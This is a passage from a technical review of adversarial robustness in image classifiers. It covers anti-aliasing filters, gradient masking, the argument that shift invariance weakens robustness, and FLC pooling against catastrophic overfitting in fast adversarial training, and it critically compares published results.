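| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 83.58 / 82.95 | 42.08 / 39.50 | 22.28 / 38.29 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 43.95 / 43.92 | 9.51 / 7.92 | 20.61 / 33.62 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 55.57 / 57.01 | 18.75 / 15.48 | 26.29 / 47.10 |

Anti-aliasing improved L2 robustness in every case, by up to 21 points, without large losses of clean accuracy. It lowered L-infinity robustness at strength 8 in every case. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe the L-infinity results as statistically equal, but with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone probably does not explain three of the four losses. At strength 2, anti-aliasing caused no consistent loss, and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 gained 2.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suggest that the filters restrict what the network can learn, and that plain adversarial training may overfit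 to the L-infinity PGD attack used in both training and testing.

In theory, for a single stride of 2, a filter should double the L2 size that an attack needs in the worst case, so the filtered network at strength 8 should do about as well as the unfiltered one at strength 4. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller than a doubling. The filtered network scored 38.29 percent at strength 8, while the unfiltered one scored 22.28 percent at strength 8 and 50.96 percent at strength 4. On TinyImageNet, the filtered ResNet-50 scored 47.10 percent at strength 8, almost as much as the unfiltered one at strength 2 (48.07 percent). That corresponds to a factor of nearly four, which would take two strides in succession.

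An attack that works poorly could also produce such a result. Under L2-bounded FGSM, the filtered ResNet-50 scored 56.30 percent on TinyImageNet at strength 2 and 54.43 percent at strength 8, a drop of less than 2 points for an attack four times as large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both L2 attacks appear completely beaten here, but when extra strength makes so little difference, the first suspicion should be that the attack isn't finding the adversarial images that exist.

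### Gradient masking

A network exhibits gradient masking when its gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial images that lie within the bound, which makes measured robustness higher than true robustness. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many proposed defences had relied on masking and failed against stronger attacks.

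Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking is not a concern for their networks. Every layer is differentiable and behaves the same way in training and testing, and the networks would not have trained properly if their gradients were masked. They regard PGD as a strongly adapted attack because it uses the exact gradient of the defended network.

This argument rules out some forms of masking, such as layers that have no useful gradient or that add random changes at test time, but not others. In Croce and Hein's example, rescaling the output scores causes masking even though every layer remains differentiable. One-step adversarial training can also cause masking in a network with no unusual layers. After such training, an unfiltered 18-layer ResNet in Grabinski and colleagues' experiments scored 90.37 percent under FGSM and zero under AutoAttack.

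Successful training doesn't show that a network's gradients are useful to an attack either. Training follows the gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over many images, whereas an attack follows the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image. The attack's gradient also has to remain informative as the image moves towards the perturbation bound.

The quantile ReLU is a specific reason for caution. The quantile of a channel is the value at one position, or an interpolation between two, so its gradient is nonzero only at those positions. When the attack reorders the values so that a different position determines the quantile, the gradient changes abruptly. The gradient is correct at each point, but may be a poor guide to what happens a short distance away.

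The gradient masking in these networks cannot be complete, because PGD lowered accuracy much further than FGSM did. At strength 8 under the L-infinity bound, PGD reduced the accuracy of the networks without adversarial training to between 0.1 and 5.7 percent. Only the high accuracies are in doubt, including the 61.67 percent at strength 2 and the L2 results on TinyImageNet.

### What stronger evaluations would add

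Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not run AutoAttack, and they left the attacks they did run at their default settings except for the number of steps. AutoAttack would have been a better test, mainly because its Square Attack needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses AutoAttack for this reason, arguing that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the result. AutoAttack was still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

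Accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack can differ widely even for adversarially trained networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a Wide-ResNet scored 51.31 percent under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack. Weaker attacks still often rank methods correctly. Across training methods and architectures, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reached the same conclusions with a combination of FGSM and PGD as with AutoAttack in nearly all cases. In the two exceptions, robustness improved under the weaker attacks but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. The study also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

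FLC pooling may be another exception. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) lists results for several defences of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all at an L-infinity bound of 1/255.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 91.26 | 42.86 | 27.03 | 12.41 |
| FLC pooling | 91.52 | 52.49 | 30.25 | 8.48 |
| Penalty on high-frequency kernels | 90.54 | 53.12 | 44.42 | 29.14 |
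| Enlarged first layer | 83.09 | 59.56 | 59.98 | 55.14 |
| One-step adversarial training | 70.31 | 49.93 | 46.34 | 36.47 |

The benefit of FLC pooling shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 10 points under FGSM to 3 under PGD, and under AutoAttack it becomes a loss of 4. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks may differ in training. The FLC result appears to come from an earlier comparison by Lukasik and colleagues (2023), while Suresh and colleagues took the unfiltered baseline from a public code repository. The loss under AutoAttack is still a good reason not to accept a gain of 3 points under PGD as real robustness.

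Lukasik and colleagues' own method, a penalty on high-frequency kernels, did much better than FLC pooling under AutoAttack at nearly the same clean accuracy. The penalty discourages sharp variation in the learned kernels but does not prevent aliasing at the strides. This suggests that smooth filters contribute to robustness directly and that reduced aliasing is partly a by-product.

Suresh and colleagues' method changes only the first layer, using 256 kernels of 15 by 15 followed by a 5-by-5 max-pooling layer with stride 1. The network's accuracy is slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is a warning sign because PGD's 40 small steps should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM's single large step. But AutoAttack, a much better test, lowered accuracy by only another 5 points, so most of the measured robustness remains under it. They also report that the network was more robust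 with a pooling stride of 2 than with a stride of 1. If aliasing were the main weakness, subsampling without a filter should have made the network less robust, although kernels this large can blur their input heavily beforehand.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, can be stronger. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks and checks that each attack has converged. An adaptive attack on a network with strong filters could restrict its perturbation to low frequencies, which the filters let through. An adaptive attack on the quantile ReLU could hold each quantile fixed for several steps or replace it with a smoother average when computing gradients.

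Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that, on ImageNet, even the enlarged first layer does not make a network robust without adversarial training. This agrees with ASAP's accuracy of about 1 percent or less under APGD.

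## The argument that shift invariance weakens adversarial robustness

Anti-aliasing usually makes a network's labels more stable when the image shifts, which should go together with better robustness if attacks exploit aliasing. However, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a network which has to give every shifted copy of an image the same label has fewer ways to tell classes apart, and that an attacker can exploit this. Their argument concerns circular shifts, which wrap round at the edges of the image.

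### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. It compares this score, w · x, with a threshold T. Suppose the classifier must separate two classes, A and B, and give every circular shift of a training image the same label as the image itself.

1. Average the score over all d shifts of an image. Each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average is (1/d)(Σw)(Σx), where Σw is the sum of the weights and Σx the sum of the pixel values.
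2. All the shifts have the same label, so all their scores lie on the same side of T, and so does their average.
3. For every image a in class A and b in class B, this gives (1/d)(Σw)(Σa) < T < (1/d)(Σw)(Σb). Only the sums of the pixel values differ between the two sides, so the classifier can separate the classes only if their average brightness already separates them.
4. The margin is the gap between the two classes' scores when w has length 1. It cannot exceed the gap between the averaged scores, which is (Σw/√d) · (Σb − Σa)/√d. The first factor is at most 1, and reaches 1 only if all the weights are equal.

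The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore weights all pixels equally, and its margin is the smallest difference (Σb − Σa)/√d between the classes.

Singla and colleagues apply this to two images. One has a single white dot (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a black dot (value −1) in the same place. A classifier that looks only at the dot's position has a margin of 2. If it must also recognise the dots wherever they move, the margin falls to

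2/√d

For a 28-by-28 image, d is 784 and the margin is 2/28, or about 0.07. The decision boundary lies halfway between the classes, so an attacker who starts from the white dot needs an L2 change of 1/28. Subtracting 1/784 from every pixel is enough. If 256 brightness levels cover the range from black to white, 1/784 is about a sixth of one level.

Shift invariance alone does not force such a small margin, however. Consider a rule that ignores position, adding the largest and smallest values in the image and calling the dot white if the result is positive. The smallest change that fools it on a white dot lowers the dot to 0.5 and some other pixel to −0.5, which is an L2 change of about 0.71 whatever the size of the image. No classifier that recognises the dots at every position can guarantee a larger margin, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart. The fragility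 in the example comes from combining shift invariance with linearity, so how far the example applies to trained networks depends on whether they behave more like the linear classifier or more like this rule.

### The neural-tangent-kernel theorem

Singla and colleagues prove that one kind of convolutional network learns the fragile linear rule. Their proof uses the result that an extremely wide network, trained by gradient descent, behaves like kernel regression, which labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the network's architecture and its random starting weights.

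The theorem covers a training set of two exactly opposite images, x and −x, with different labels. A fully connected network then classifies a new image z by the sign of z · x, and its margin on the two dots does not shrink as the image grows. For a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, the kernel K averages over all pairs of patches from the two images, and

K(z, x) − K(z, −x) = (2q/d²)(Σz)(Σx)

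where q is the number of pixels in a patch. The label depends on the sign of this difference, and therefore only on the average brightness of z.

The proof assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms and circular convolution. It also assumes an invertible kernel matrix, which excludes images whose pixel values sum to zero. The more important restriction is that the two training images are opposites, x and −x. The nonlinear part of the kernel is the same for both, so it cancels when one kernel value is subtracted from the other, and the boundary is linear. With other training images, the nonlinear part generally remains and the boundary need not be linear.

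Networks of finite width behaved as the theorem predicts on the two dots. Fooling the fully connected network took an L2 change close to 1, and the altered images looked plain grey. Fooling the convolutional network took a change of only about 1/√d, and the altered images still clearly showed the original dot.

### Experiments on real images

Singla and colleagues then compared networks with more and less shift invariance on five datasets. They used PGD attacks under L2 and L-infinity bounds, and for the smaller datasets they specified ten steps and one random restart. The table gives the networks' shift consistency.

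| Dataset | Less consistent networks (%) | More consistent networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected: 16 to 21 | One circular convolutional layer: 100 by design |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet: 34.8; sparse fully connected: 29.2 | Five ResNets: above 75 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet: 78.1 | Other convolutional networks: above 85 |
| ImageNet, after training on ImageNet-21k | Vision transformers: 78.1 and 83.5 | ResNets: 87.2 and 88.3 |

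In every row, the less consistent networks were more robust to attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of digits and clothes), both types of network had similar accuracy on clean images, and the fully connected networks' advantage was largest under strong attacks. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under attack.

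Most of these comparisons change far more than shift invariance. AlexNet has large first-layer kernels and fully connected final layers, and Suresh and colleagues found that large first-layer kernels can make a network more robust by themselves. AlexNet and the fully connected network were also less accurate than the ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 images. Singla and colleagues do rule out batch normalisation, which earlier work had blamed for adversarial vulnerability, as an explanation, because VGG networks without it were still much less robust than AlexNet.

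The transformers differ from ResNets in almost every component, and it is not clear that they are generally less stable under shifts. Gruver and colleagues found no such difference between transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy. A weak attack could also make some networks look more robust than others. Ten steps of PGD with one restart may miss many adversarial images, especially if a network's gradients are uninformative, and AutoAttack would have been a better check.

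The best-controlled comparison varies the padding in a single architecture on MNIST, with one convolutional layer of 1,000 kernels, each 28 by 28 pixels. Without padding, a kernel fits the image in only one position, so the network is fully connected with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding lets the kernels slide without changing the number of weights.

| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
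|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency (%) | 18.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 97.8 |

The networks with more shift invariance were less robust under both bounds. This is much better evidence than the comparison with AlexNet, but padding also changes the pooling, from an average over one position without padding to an average over about 800 with full padding. A digit may match a kernel strongly at only a few of these positions, while an attacker can slightly change the response at all of them. Taking the maximum over positions would give the same invariance without this averaging, so repeating the experiment with global max-pooling would help show whether the invariance or the averaging causes the loss of robustness.

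### When shift invariance helps

Singla and colleagues also found a case where the shift-invariant network was more robust. They made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, each class consists of n random signals at right angles to one another. In the second, both classes consist of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even in the other. The table gives the average L2 change needed to fool each network.

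| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shifted copies of a single random signal span all 2,000 dimensions. Shifting a wave adds no new dimensions, because the result is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency. The convolutional network was two to three times as robust as the fully connected one on the waves, but less than half as robust on the random signals.

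The waves also show that we can infer little about a nonlinear network from the linear theorem. Every wave averages to zero, so neither average brightness nor any shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes. The convolutional network must have learned to separate them by something else, which was harder to attack.

A further test suggests that the margin matters more than the dimension. Singla and colleagues gave all the signals in a class a shared component of strength p, which guarantees a margin of at least √2 · p. At p = 0, the fully connected network was less robust on larger datasets, and its average distance fell from 0.106 at n = 50 to 0.060 at n = 200. At p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. They did not run this test on the convolutional network, because the shared component does not control the margin between shifted copies.

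### Trade-offs with rotation and translation

Other researchers have studied whether robustness to rotations and translations conflicts with robustness to small pixel changes. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that rotating or translating an image can fool leading classifiers. It also found that gradient-based attacks cannot reliably find the worst rotation or translation, so what is known about pixel attacks does not directly apply to these changes.

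*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to translation conflicts with robustness to L-infinity attacks on a simple artificial task. In this task, one strong feature indicates the label, and many weak features each give a little information about it. A small L-infinity attack can reverse all the weak features at once but barely affects the strong one. A translation of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to translation, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to L-infinity attacks.

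Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a similar result for random transformations. Here the strong feature stays in place but agrees with the label only with probability p, and rotation rearranges the weak ones. The proof considers attacks that change each feature by at most 4/√d, as *Can we have it all?* specifies in its supplement. If a classifier's accuracy on transformed images is s, its accuracy under attack is at most

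1 − s(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.75, a classifier that is 90 percent accurate on transformed images can be at most 70 percent accurate under attack. In both proofs, the conflict comes from the features available in the data. Neither proof depends on how a network downsamples, so they give no particular reason to expect a low-pass filter to reduce adversarial robustness.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly large random rotations and translations. As the range grew, the networks' predictions changed less often when images were rotated or translated, but more often under PGD attacks. For a VGG-16 trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, attacks with an L-infinity bound of 2/255 changed the prediction on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Conversely, adversarial training with larger bounds made networks less stable under rotation and translation.

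When they combined rotations with adversarial training, the losses were at least partly a matter of general accuracy:

| Training of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Randomly rotated (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| PGD with rotations up to 180° | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |
| Rotations first, then gradually harder rotations and attacks | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

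Adding rotations lowered accuracy by 12 points under PGD and by 25 points on clean images. But as a share of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack rose from 56 to 60 percent. The gradual schedule improved on the second network in all three columns, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the network was trained.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that symmetry built into the architecture instead improves adversarial robustness. They added layers equivariant to rotation or scaling and used no adversarial training. A ten-layer network built entirely from equivariant layers reached 64.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a perturbation bound of 0.01, about 2.6/255.

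The benefit depended heavily on the design. Joining the outputs of parallel ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers worked well, but combining the same three branches with learned weights left almost no accuracy under stronger PGD attacks. When Wang and colleagues attacked images that were already corrupted, even the design with joined outputs averaged 2.95 percent accuracy at a bound of 0.01, against 7.28 percent for the ordinary network. They also show theoretically that, under certain conditions, the gradient has the same size for every rotated copy of an image. That gradient could still be large, so the theory cannot explain the gains by itself.

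### Whether the argument applies to anti-aliased networks

Shift invariance is a property of a network's final output, while aliasing arises in its feature maps. The convolutional networks in Singla and colleagues' MNIST experiments never subsample, so strides cause no aliasing. They are shift-invariant because they average over all positions at the end, and they would remain so however much fine detail their feature maps contained. A different network could filter every feature map before subsampling, then feed the last one into a fully connected layer that treats each position differently. It would have little aliasing but no built-in shift invariance.

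Ordinary networks with strides are already partly shift-invariant. As Singla and colleagues note, a network with circular padding and global pooling is exactly invariant to shifts by any multiple of P, the product of its strides. An 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 halves the resolution of its feature maps three times, so P is 8. Anti-aliasing makes the network more stable under shifts that are not multiples of P.

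The linear theorem extends to this case. A linear classifier that has to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of P can give equal weight to every P-th pixel in each direction and ignore the rest. In the one-dot example, its margin is then 2P/√d. For a 32-by-32 image and P = 8, this is 0.5, compared with 0.06 for full invariance. If trained networks behaved like this classifier, removing aliasing could make the perturbation needed to fool them up to eight times smaller.

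FLC pooling, which downsamples without adding aliasing, gives a rough test of this argument. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues measured the shift consistency of 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial attacks.

| Downsampling | Clean accuracy (%) | Shift consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 94.78 | 86.48 |
| BlurPool | 95.04 | 86.19 |
| Adaptive filter | 94.97 | 91.47 |
| FLC pooling | 94.66 | 94.46 |

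FLC pooling removed more than half of the label changes. In the companion experiment with the same architecture, accuracy under PGD rose slightly, whereas the linear example suggests a large loss. The test is not very sensitive, because the unfiltered network had little robustness to lose and was trained separately for each experiment. The later comparison by Suresh and colleagues found a four-point loss under AutoAttack, though differences in training could explain it.

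The results for L2 attacks are harder to reconcile with the argument. Singla and colleagues' theorem concerns the L2 margin, so L2 robustness should fall first. But in all four of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's comparisons of adversarially trained networks, anti-aliasing raised L2 robustness at the highest attack strength, at least under PGD.

Because BlurPool left consistency unchanged here, we can also learn less about shift invariance from its other results on small images. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that BlurPool suits larger images better.

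### Polyphase networks as a separate test

Filters change both aliasing and shift invariance, so experiments with filters alone cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The largest-norm rule of Chaman and Dokmanić changes shift invariance without a filter, leaving the aliased content in place. The rule is a form of polyphase sampling, which is named after a feature map's polyphase components, the four grids of values that stride 2 could keep.

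*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule for choosing a grid with a learned one, because perfect invariance is useless by itself. Even a network that always outputs zero is perfectly invariant. Saha and Gokhale (2024), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, mix the four grids with learned weights instead of choosing one. They trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet five times with each method. Pixels that leave the image are lost in their standard shifts, but not in circular shifts.

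| Downsampling | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, circular shifts (%) | Consistency, standard shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 76.31 | 87.56 | 89.05 |
| BlurPool, five weights | 76.33 | 90.55 | 90.70 |
| Largest-norm grid | 76.07 | 100 | 90.95 |
| Learned choice of grid | 78.29 | 100 | 91.74 |
| Learned mixture of grids | 80.24 | 100 | 92.87 |

The largest-norm method and BlurPool have nearly the same accuracy and the same consistency under standard shifts, but their consistency under circular shifts differs by more than nine points. If circular shift invariance makes networks fragile, the largest-norm network should be clearly easier to attack than the BlurPool network and the unfiltered one. If aliasing is the main weakness, the BlurPool network should be the most robust of the three, and choosing a grid should help little.

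Saha and Gokhale report that networks with their learned mixture resisted adversarial attacks better than networks with earlier pooling methods. Since the mixture is exactly invariant to circular shifts, this contradicts the simplest version of Singla and colleagues' prediction. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance. The mixture is a weighted average of neighbouring values, so it can also blur, and with equal weights it would be average pooling. It is also trained with two additional losses, which push the weights away from extreme or equal values and teach the layer to undo shifts. The networks that choose a single grid are just as invariant to circular shifts, so any advantage of the mixture over them must come from something other than that invariance.

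*Alias-Free Convnets* also reports better robustness than other shift-invariant methods, but the attacker in that comparison can only translate the image. A network that is invariant to translations resists this attack by design, even if it is not robust to changes in pixel values.

A cleaner test would train the unfiltered, BlurPool and largest-norm networks with the same code and several random seeds, and attack all three under L2 and L-infinity bounds. With the largest-norm rule, a tiny change in the input can make the layer select a different grid, which abruptly changes its output. Gradients do not predict this switch, so PGD could overstate the network's robustness. The test should therefore include an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, and one designed to change which grid the network selects.

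## Aliasing and catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training

Removing aliasing did little by itself against strong attacks, so in 2022 Grabinski and colleagues combined adversarial training with FLC pooling, which downsamples by deleting every frequency too high for the new resolution. They chose one-step FGSM training because it is fast. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, one epoch took 14.6 seconds with ordinary training, 27.3 seconds with FGSM training and 115.4 seconds with PGD training. Adding FLC pooling lengthened the FGSM epoch to 34.5 seconds, still less than a third of the PGD time.

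One-step training is unreliable, however, because of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to near zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Grabinski and colleagues claim that FLC pooling prevents this collapse. If so, anti-aliasing would help far more here than in any of the experiments without adversarial training.

### How the collapse unfolds

FGSM assumes that the loss L is almost linear near an image x:

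L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

The change δ = ε · sign(∇L) maximizes the right-hand side among all changes of at most ε per pixel value. The attack is therefore strong only where the approximation is accurate. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) reports that several groups found the loss to be highly nonlinear in collapsed networks. In these networks, the FGSM step no longer increases the loss, and training continues on altered images that the network classifies easily.

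Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with checkpoints saved every 25 batches. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 percent from one epoch to the next, and the drop took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. Over the same interval, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the adversarial images that PGD found.

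Weak attacks can miss the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 percent while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Detecting it therefore requires a reasonably strong attack, which uses up some of the time that one-step training saves.

### Rising aliasing as a warning

Grabinski and colleagues reported in 2022 that aliasing increases strongly when adversarially trained networks overfit, and they proposed using aliasing to decide when to stop training. In their abstract, they call the problem robust overfitting, which usually means a gradual loss of robustness on test images. In a 2025 dissertation that incorporates this work, Grabinski applies the claim to the sudden collapse in FGSM training.

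The usual early-stopping rule runs a multi-step attack on a small set of images after each epoch and stops training when accuracy drops past a chosen threshold. The aliasing rule instead tracks how much the spectra of the strided feature maps differ from those of alias-free versions, and is meant to stop training before the collapse. It should take less compute, since measuring aliasing requires only a few Fourier transforms and no attack.

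Such a rule could work even if aliasing does not cause the collapse. There is good reason to expect aliasing to rise as a consequence of the collapse. Once FGSM stops finding adversarial images, the network is in effect training on nearly clean data, and ordinarily trained networks usually score higher on this measure than robust ones. The measure would also rise if the values in the feature maps simply grew larger.

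How useful the rule is depends on how early aliasing rises. In Pan's experiments, the only consistent warning was a decline in the cosine over the last 200 to 300 batches, which is less than one epoch of 383 batches. None of the statistics that Pan measured once per epoch gave a reliable warning, though Pan did not track aliasing. Grabinski and colleagues used larger batches, about 98 per epoch, so the same number of batches would span two or three of their epochs. A rule that checks aliasing once per epoch might therefore work in their setting but fail in Pan's unless it also restores an earlier checkpoint.

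### FLC pooling with FGSM training

For the main experiment, Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs in batches of 512, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.2. They trained the much wider Wide-ResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs with a peak of 0.08. The training attack took a step of 10/255 and then clipped the perturbation to 8/255. This is the same as plain FGSM unless the attack starts from a random point, as in the "Fast FGSM" recipe they cite. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten random restarts. In the table, both PGD and AutoAttack have an L-infinity bound of 8/255.

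| Downsampling | PreAct: clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Wide-ResNet: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Usual, with early stopping | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 | 28.54 |
| BlurPool | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive filter | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 | 0.00 |
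| FLC pooling | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 | 38.37 |

Only the FLC networks stayed robust without early stopping. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this, since AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone. The robustness also extended to L2 attacks with a bound of 0.5, where the PreAct-ResNet-18 scored 55.58 percent with FLC pooling and 0.01 percent with the usual downsampling.

Early stopping did badly on the PreAct-ResNet-18, probably because training stopped too late. If training stops only after accuracy drops, the network keeps its weights from after the drop unless an earlier checkpoint is restored. Early stopping reached 28.54 percent on the Wide-ResNet, so part of FLC pooling's advantage on the smaller network comes from a poorly timed stop.

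Grabinski and colleagues repeated the test with a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Downsampling | CINIC-10, PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.31 | 15.41 | 11.13 |
| Usual, with early stopping | 27.55 | 15.51 | 10.88 |
| BlurPool | 1.29 | 16.81 | 12.43 |
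| Adaptive filter | 0.05 | 18.68 | 6.05 |
| Wavelet pooling | 1.76 | 18.36 | 13.76 |
| FLC pooling | 36.28 | 19.83 | 15.40 |

The CINIC-10 results show the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 results. The table leaves out AutoAttack for CINIC-10 because the FLC network scored 49.61 percent under it, well above its 36.28 percent under PGD. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is optimised for the CIFAR datasets and weaker on CINIC-10. The PGD score is the relevant one because each successful PGD attack proves that an adversarial image exists.

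No network collapsed on CIFAR-100, so this experiment cannot show that FLC pooling prevents collapse. FLC pooling did raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3 points over the usual downsampling, and wavelet pooling raised it by 2.6. Grabinski and colleagues say that collapse comes later on CIFAR-100 because the task is harder. But they also used a peak learning rate of 0.01, a twentieth of the rate they used on CIFAR-10, and the lower rate alone could have kept training stable. Pan found at least nine collapsed runs on CIFAR-100 in public training logs, so networks can collapse on this dataset.

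### ImageNet, common corruptions and training cost

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling for 150 epochs, using FGSM with a bound of 4/255. They compared it with published networks from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM training with FLC pooling | 63.52 | 27.29 |
| One-step training, Wong and colleagues (2020) | 55.62 | 26.24 |
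| Multi-step training, Robustness library (2019) | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| Multi-step training, Salman and colleagues (2020) | 64.02 | 34.96 |

The network with FLC pooling scored eight points higher in clean accuracy and one point higher in robust accuracy than the other one-step network. The filter may have little to do with this difference, because the two networks were trained with different recipes and there is no ResNet-50 with the usual downsampling from the same code. The network of Wong and colleagues also used one-step training, with ordinary downsampling, and did not collapse, which is evidence that FLC pooling is not needed to prevent collapse.

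After FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the PreAct-ResNet-18 with FLC pooling classified 76.15 percent of corrupted images correctly, compared with 71.81 percent for the collapsed network. The FLC network also did slightly better than the ordinarily trained network with the usual downsampling (74.38 percent), though its clean accuracy was ten points lower. For the Wide-ResNet, the collapsed network did better than the FLC network, with 77.33 percent compared with 75.44. On CIFAR-100, FLC pooling raised accuracy on corrupted images from 41.22 to 44.18 percent. Preventing collapse therefore does not consistently improve robustness to common corruptions.

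In its comparison of running times, the paper lists 11.82 percent for early stopping and 38.41 percent for FLC pooling as AutoAttack accuracies, but these are the PGD results from the main experiment. The AutoAttack results were 3.76 and 36.69 percent. The comparison also gives 40.35 percent for a PGD-trained network. FLC pooling took less than a third of the time of PGD training, and its accuracy was within two points if the 40.35 percent is also a PGD result, or almost four points lower if it is an AutoAttack result.

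### A repeat with three random seeds

In the 2023 ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds per network. The networks again included the PreAct-ResNet-18, and the stated number of epochs, batch size, peak learning rate and attack bound were the same as in 2022. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Unfiltered (%) | FLC pooling (%) | ASAP (%) |
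|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88 | 32.23 ± 0.68 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35 | 29.69 ± 11.81 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35 | 33.15 ± 0.19 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The unfiltered PreAct-ResNet-18 did not collapse with any of the three seeds, although the same type of network had ended at 0.16 percent in 2022. Some unreported change in training must have prevented the collapse without a filter. FLC pooling improved on the unfiltered network by only 0.6 points.

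The other two unfiltered networks have large standard deviations, which fit two runs at about 32 percent and one near zero for ResNet-18, and two runs at about 35 percent and one near zero for Wide-ResNet-50-2. So collapse appears to have been a matter of chance, affecting about two of the nine unfiltered runs.

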